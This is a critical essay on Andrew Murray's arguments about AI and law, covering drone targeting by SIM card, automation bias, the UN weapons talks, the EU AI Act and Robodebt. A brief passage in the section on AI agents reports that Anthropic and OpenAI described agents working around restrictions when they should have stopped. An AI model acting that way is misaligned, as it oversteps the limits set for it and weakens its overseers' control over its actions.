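Murray's example is a whistle-blower's account of American drone strikes in Afghanistan. The National Security Agency located wanted men by the SIM cards in their phones, and drone crews attacked those locations, sometimes with little other evidence of who was carrying the phones. The whistle-blower estimated that about 90 per cent of the people killed were not the intended targets. Murray said in the interview that the Department of Defense had admitted to the tracking, but the book more carefully attributes the claim to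 the whistle-blower.

The 90 per cent includes both people killed because they were carrying somebody else's phone and bystanders killed beside a correctly identified man. The bystanders died because someone decided to fire a missile at a place where other people were, not because the data were wrong, so the figure is not an error rate for SIM tracking.

Murray asks the reader to imagine a 23-year-old officer presented with a target that the intelligence agencies, the drone and the chain of command have all identified as valid. Hardly anyone in that position would refuse, and Murray describes the human as "just the biological switch that the machine is pressing".

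But much of the pressure on this officer comes from military hierarchy, and the same order would be just as hard to refuse if the target had come from a human informant. Woodcock, whose blog post was the most critical response to the lecture, has since argued that human agency in targeting is spread across commanders, legal advisers and analysts, so it makes little sense to look for it in one person. If those people have weighed the attack properly, there is nothing sinister in the operator's obedience. The danger is that they all rely on the same phone match and each assumes someone else has checked it.

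Murray allows that people sometimes resist, and mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and the system showed only five missiles, though Murray describes him facing a massive strike and declining to press the button. Petrov judged it a false alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch either. The corrected story supports Murray better than his own version does, because Petrov had grounds for doubt and a second source of evidence, which an operator who sees only a phone match lacks.

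In the interview, Murray first proposes that the UN talks turn to semi-autonomous weapons and new rules of engagement for them. He wants operators to know how the data were gathered and processed, and he wants a more demanding process for authorising strikes. He also wants politicians to oversee military technology and the money spent on it, which he sees as mostly a matter for domestic law. The proposal about operators faces the transparency paradox. Murray says that these decisions have to be very quick, and someone with a few seconds can't study how a signals agency matched two SIM cards. Independent confirmation of who is holding the phone, like the independent check that Petrov's radar provided, would probably help more.

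### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output over one's own knowledge. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Volunteers with a computer aid that was usually right did worse than those without one. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

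Later work suggests the effect is less uniform. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment on identifying aircraft with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The people who knew least about AI slightly distrusted its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were civilians and no lives were at stake, so the results may not apply to drone crews, but they suggest that training makes a difference. In 2025 Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University similarly recommended that armed forces set clear limits on what each decision-support system is for and train its users better.

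The closest parallel to Murray's officer comes from Gaza. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man, although the officers understood that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently. If the officers' accounts are accurate, "biological switch" is a fair description of their work. But by their account, commanders had decided that such a brief check was enough, so the human choice had moved up the hierarchy rather than disappeared.

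Woodcock distinguishes two kinds of decision-support system, software that helps a commander but does not act by itself. One kind recommends a decision, and the other supplies information for it. The difference matters for the rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Woodcock considers recommendation systems unfit for this judgement because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and their weight depends on the circumstances of each attack. Software can only compare the attack with patterns in its training data, without understanding what a life is worth.

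Systems that supply information leave the judgement to the commander, but Woodcock warns that they can still distort it through errors, bias and opacity. For instance, researchers have made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier misclassified as a rifle. SIM tracking is a system that supplies information. A commander can receive a phone's location and still consider the civilians nearby carefully, so "switch" overstates what the technology does by itself. Yet the commander weighs those civilians against the advantage of killing a particular man. If that man has given his phone to a cousin, the strike offers no such advantage, and the commander cannot discover this by weighing more carefully.

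### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 and still have no treaty. The latest conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The United States also opposed stronger terms, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

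Even if the Geneva talks had succeeded, they might not have resolved Murray's complaint. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and Woodcock found that they had not addressed how decision-support software affects proportionality. Such software faces fewer obstacles to deployment than an autonomous weapon and is less likely to be regulated by new rules. International humanitarian law binds the commander who uses it, but a treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would not have affected the SIM-card strikes.

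### "Very A and not terribly I"

Murray does not think highly of the machines themselves, calling AI "very A and not terribly I". A robot that had to open a taped box would not think to look for scissors, and AI does not act on its own initiative.

This description is badly out of date as of late 2026. Any current chatbot would suggest scissors. AI agents, which are language models that plan and use other software, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they try another tool when the first one fails. They still usually start with a person's instruction, but they don't always follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported agents that worked around restrictions when they should have stopped.

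Language models weaken Murray's argument about lost context more than any other part of his argument. He had in mind systems that take in only what fits a database field, but a language model can read a letter. His loan applicant could now explain her money management course in her own words, although the bank might still give it no weight.

Murray's argument about the human in the loop has become more important. It applies even to simple systems such as PredPol, which used three facts about each crime, and SIM tracking, which matched phones. AI agents bring the same problem to ordinary office work. An agent may work for hours and then ask a person to approve the result, and that person often has little to go on except the agent's own summary. Programmers can at least run tests, which give them a second source, something like Petrov's radar, but a manager approving an agent's assessment of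 a benefit claim may have none.

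## Whether AI needs new binding law and a world body

Murray thinks that AI changes how people learn about the world and make decisions in every part of life, and that lawmakers therefore cannot deal with it one field at a time, by amending the rules on car insurance, then copyright, then hiring. He told van den Meerssche that such work misses the larger question of how AI changes what it means to apply law at all, and likened it to "the Law of the Horse", a phrase the American judge Frank Easterbrook made famous in 1996. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting every case about horses, from sales to kicks, would teach less than ordinary courses on contract and tort. A general law of AI looks more like the horse course than a chapter on AI in a tort textbook does, so the comparison works against Murray.

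The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agrees with Murray about the scale of the change but disagrees about its effect on law. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that AI alters nearly every aspect of social behaviour but not the "fundamental roots" of law, which lie in persuading people to behave in ways that keep people secure. If she is right, lawmakers may need many new rules but not a new idea of law.

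A change that reaches every field need not call for the same rules in each. Coglianese (2023) warned in *Regulating Machine Learning* that the uses of machine learning are so varied that even specialised agencies will find them hard to regulate. A single AI regulator would face even more variety. According to Brunel University London's *New study*, the law academic Asress Gikay thinks Britain should not rush to copy the EU in applying similar standards to all sectors, though Gikay also finds Britain's own approach inadequate.

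Murray took a more moderate position two years before the book, in an article with Julia Black, a regulation scholar at LSE. In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, Black and Murray (2019) wanted existing regulators, such as those for medical devices, to write AI rules for their own fields quickly. But they warned that relying only on them would produce a patchwork with gaps, overlaps and conflicting aims. The risk of a patchwork is a better reason for a general law than structural change is, because it gives the law a definite purpose, to cover the uses that no regulator is responsible for.

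### Ethics against law

When Murray gave his lecture, most official texts on AI were voluntary. An EU expert group had published guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles the next month, and the G20 had endorsed principles based on them in June. Murray classes all of these as ethical codes. Black and Murray counted seven philosophers or ethicists and four lawyers in the EU group. The group's guidelines required AI to be lawful, but only in the sense of complying with existing laws.

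The practical argument against such codes is that companies can use voluntary commitments to avoid or delay binding rules, a practice known as ethics washing. Black and Murray point out that a company will put a legal duty, such as one it owes to its investors, ahead of an ethical promise when the two conflict. They add that soft rules work best in established professions. Doctors who break medical ethics can lose their licence, but AI developers have no licensing body, no long-standing norms and no settled way of turning principles into practice. Black and Murray also compare AI ethics with the computer ethics of the 1980s and 1990s, which they think gave governments an excuse not to set binding standards for the internet.

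Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its principles without needing anyone's permission. Governments can repeal laws too, but they usually have to do so in public and get a parliament to agree.

Murray's theoretical argument is weaker. He treats ethics as a return to natural law, which he thinks suited the world before it moved to legal positivism. But positivism is a view about which rules count as law, and it leaves open which values should guide lawmakers. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, spent much of his life trying to reform English law on moral grounds. A positivist can consistently say that the OECD principles are not law and that parliaments should enact them.

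The argument also conflicts with Murray's other views. He complained in the interview that what people consider ethical varies from place to place, which is almost the opposite of the idea that natural law holds everywhere. If law should reflect a society's common values, as he wishes, someone has to work out what those values require of a credit-scoring system before a legislature can write them into law. The ethical codes at least began that work, and his practical argument is enough to show that it should not end with them.

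### The case against risk tiers

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 went further than a code by proposing binding requirements, but mainly for "high-risk" uses. A use would normally count as high-risk only if serious harm was likely in its sector, such as health care or transport, and the use itself was dangerous. Software that diagnosed patients could qualify, but a hospital's appointment system normally would not. Providers of other AI systems could volunteer for a quality label.

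Murray objects that regulators cannot tell in advance which technologies will matter. Nobody in the 1990s would have called Amazon, then an online bookshop, risky. He also thinks the White Paper focuses on the wrong kind of harm. If the danger of AI is its effect on people's choices, Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may matter as much as a medical tool, because so many people let it choose what they hear and see.

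One reply is that a regulator with limited staff and money has to set priorities, and giving Siri as much attention as a diagnostic system would leave less time for the diagnostic system. A faulty diagnostic system can kill a patient, whereas Siri's effect on a user's independence is hard even to define. Black and Murray themselves saw little evidence that regulators had the skills to assess all the uses of AI in their fields.

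Murray's account of the internet's history also weakens the Amazon example. He told van den Meerssche that leaving the internet alone in the 1990s was "probably the right decision", and that the mistake was not revisiting that decision around 2005. This supports reviewing the ranking regularly, but it does not show that ranking is wrong.

The article with Black even includes a ranking of risks that could cover Siri. It sorts them by whether they fall on individuals or spread through a whole system, and by whether compensation can remedy the harm.

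| | Compensation can put the harm right | Compensation cannot put it right |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to individuals** | Liability afterwards, as for negligence | Licensing and monitoring, as for medicines |
| **Harm through a system** | Rules in advance as well as remedies afterwards, as for payment systems | Strict control of both development and use, as for nuclear power |

Black and Murray say the internet should have been treated as a systemic risk, like payment systems, but governments treated it as a set of separate harms to individuals. An AI assistant that slightly changed the choices of a hundred million people could also be a systemic risk, even if no single user had much to complain about. Their 2019 article presents this "risk/benefit calculus" as a good way to begin regulating AI, and Murray does not explain in the book why he gave it up. He needs to object that the White Paper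 left systemic harm out of its ranking.

### The International Office for AI

Murray proposes an International Office for AI, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), two UN agencies that set common technical standards. He told van den Meerssche that without common standards, the United States and China would compete for the AI market and each would write rules to suit its own companies. Black and Murray had already cited a similar proposal by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for an international AI organisation that could obtain binding commitments from states.

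The book does not say what powers the office would have, which countries would belong or what would happen to one that broke its rules. The two models do not answer these questions, because they depend on incentives that AI may lack. Governments agreed on radio rules in Berlin in 1906, only ten years after Marconi's first demonstrations, because stations have to share a limited range of frequencies. A country that ignores the rules risks interference with its own broadcasts. Black and Murray observe that AI does not seem to involve such scarcity.

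ICAO cannot fine a government either. Its standards work partly because a country may refuse aircraft certified elsewhere below the agreed minimum, so a government that neglects safety can get its own airlines shut out of foreign airports. Members of an AI office could likewise deny market access to systems that had not passed an agreed test, but Murray dislikes this kind of pressure when the EU applies it.

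Murray was not consistent about who should create the office. In the NRC interview, which the Asser Institute summarised in English, he said that it was "too late for national legislation" and that the EU must establish a global organisation, like those for refugees and health. In the van den Meerssche interview, he wanted domestic regulators as well as a world body, and preferred a UN-led effort that included China. He called it "quite colonial" for Europe to tell African countries, for example, that it knew best. The two positions are compatible if the EU only proposes the body and others help design it, but he did not say so explicitly in either interview. He also admitted the differences between China and the United States might be insurmountable.

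An office with wide membership would still need governments willing to enforce its rules at home. Murray remarks in the interview that Uber failed to comply with taxi regulations more than it disrupted the taxi business. Uber grew even though those regulations were already binding.

### Two objections

In a post for the Asser Institute, Woodcock accepts much of Murray's diagnosis but objects that Murray never asked how far existing international law already presupposes human agency. If the law of armed conflict, for example, requires a commander to make an informed judgement, then a commander who merely repeats a computer's output may already be breaking it. A new treaty is needed only if existing law falls short. Woodcock leaves open whether it does and calls for evidence, but Murray's book provides little.

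The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The court looked past a nominal human decision-maker, much as Murray wants, and did so by interpreting a law from 2016. But Murray is right that the GDPR offers less protection to someone when an algorithm filters her choices without making a decision about her.

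Van den Meerssche raised a more fundamental objection. He cited the American legal scholar Julie Cohen, whose *Between Truth and Power* (2019) argues that law helped build the power of technology companies. Trade secrecy, for instance, lets a company withhold its algorithms, and the terms that users accept without reading give it their data. If so, replacing ethics with law may only give the same companies a stronger tool.

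Murray conceded nearly all of this. He said law had gone from being the rules of the game to the tools of the game, and he mentioned lawsuits that companies bring to silence critics. He thought a law for AI was "probably not going to be any better" than an ethical framework in these conditions.

This concession damages Murray's argument more than he seems to have realised, because the case for binding law depends on law doing something that ethics cannot. He could have conceded that companies shape laws while pointing out that their opponents can also use a statute against them. A borrower cannot sue over a broken ethical principle, but the SCHUFA case reached the court because a woman who had been refused a loan had a legal right to invoke. It therefore matters whether an AI law lets the people it is meant to protect enforce it, or leaves enforcement to officials whom companies can lobby.

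He also acknowledged to van den Meerssche that if the law made AI developers bear all the risk, start-ups could not afford it, and five or six companies would dominate the industry, as they do in pharmaceuticals. A strict law could thus strengthen the companies that Cohen worries about.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It is binding, as Murray wanted, but it keeps the risk tiers. King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) records that the top tier, eight categories of forbidden practice, took effect on 2 February 2025. One category, which comes close to Raz's idea of manipulation, forbids deceptive or manipulative techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A restaurant search that quietly favours places paying commission would probably not meet the harm condition. Another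 category forbids using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It concerns individuals, so it does not cover a program such as PredPol that marks places on a map.

The next tier covers high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and much police work. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias. The last requirement addresses the risk Murray raises, that a human in the loop may just agree with the machine. For some uses of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This should catch careless mistakes, but both people see the same match, so neither has the independent evidence that helped Petrov. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover Murray's drone operator.

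In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, Yadav (2025) criticizes the Act's risk tiers for rigid categories and uneven standards of risk assessment. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list by itself, but only within the eight areas that the Act already names. Regulating a future case like Amazon's as high-risk in a ninth area would require new legislation.

Murray was right to object that a list of risky uses would miss something important. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI mainly by its intended use and had no separate rules for a model that could do almost anything. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for providers of such general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. They thus repaired the list by adding another kind of risk, as Murray's article with Black would have suggested. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter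 (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the result as a shift from reactive to proactive governance but question how enforceable and future-proof it is.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and they also make Murray's contrast between ethics and law less clear. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as a way for providers to show compliance. The code differs from the ethical codes of 2019 because a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models should examine under the code, along with cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control.

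Amazon now falls under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Amazon's store as one of these platforms in 2023. Such platforms must assess systemic risks, including those to elections, and offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Because these duties depend on a platform's reach, they could apply to a company that nobody had thought risky when it was small.

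Events have also given Cohen's objection some support. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and policing, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the proposal is not proof of capture. Still, the delay would affect the human-oversight duties, the part of the Act closest to Murray's argument.

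### A treaty and two UN bodies

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the nearest thing to the binding international law that Murray asked for, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. Article 7 requires parties to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. Another article calls on them to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, the concern behind Murray's account of social media.

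The convention's wording is closer to what Murray wanted than its obligations are. A country must ratify the convention, not just sign it, before it is committed to carrying it out. The convention covers public authorities, but each party may choose whether to apply the same duties to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". Murray had insisted that the law treat governments and companies the same way. The convention also leaves out national defence, grades its measures by the severity and probability of harm, and relies on reports and meetings rather than a court. China took no part in the negotiations.

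The UN has been more inclusive and less ambitious. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence about AI, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive". The dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. ICAO sets standards for aircraft, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can set them for AI. The panel's remit also excludes military AI.

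The disagreement Murray feared has also hardened. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Two months later an American official told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. An office that China led and the United States boycotted would hardly be the collaborative effort Murray hoped for, and it would not stop the race for national advantage that he wanted the office to prevent.

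### Murray's later work

Murray has since focused more on how governments use AI on their own citizens. In the interview he had already predicted that most harmful uses of AI would be by the state, in areas such as immigration, housing and benefits. Murray (2024), in *Automated public decision making and the need for regulation*, argues that these uses need special safeguards because only the state can compel people to use its services and accept its decisions. He calls for a policy with enough regulatory oversight to protect people.

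Murray returned to the subject in a lecture to London solicitors, *Digital Legal Agents and Access to Justice* (2026). He says AI can administer law where the law works mechanically, but cannot adjudicate. He fears a system in which the parties to a £200 million contract dispute get a human judge, while a tenant who may lose her home gets an algorithm and a supervisor with no incentive to depart from it. The slides do not mention the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention or a world body.

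His main warning there is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent more than 400,000 mistaken demands to repay welfare benefits between 2016 and 2020. It assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly, and charged them with a debt if the fortnightly averages did not match what they had reported. It did not use machine learning. A royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", so Australia did not need a new law to make it illegal, as Woodcock might have pointed out. But the demands went on for years because few recipients could afford to challenge the government in court. A regulator empowered to check the calculation before the letters went out could have stopped them.
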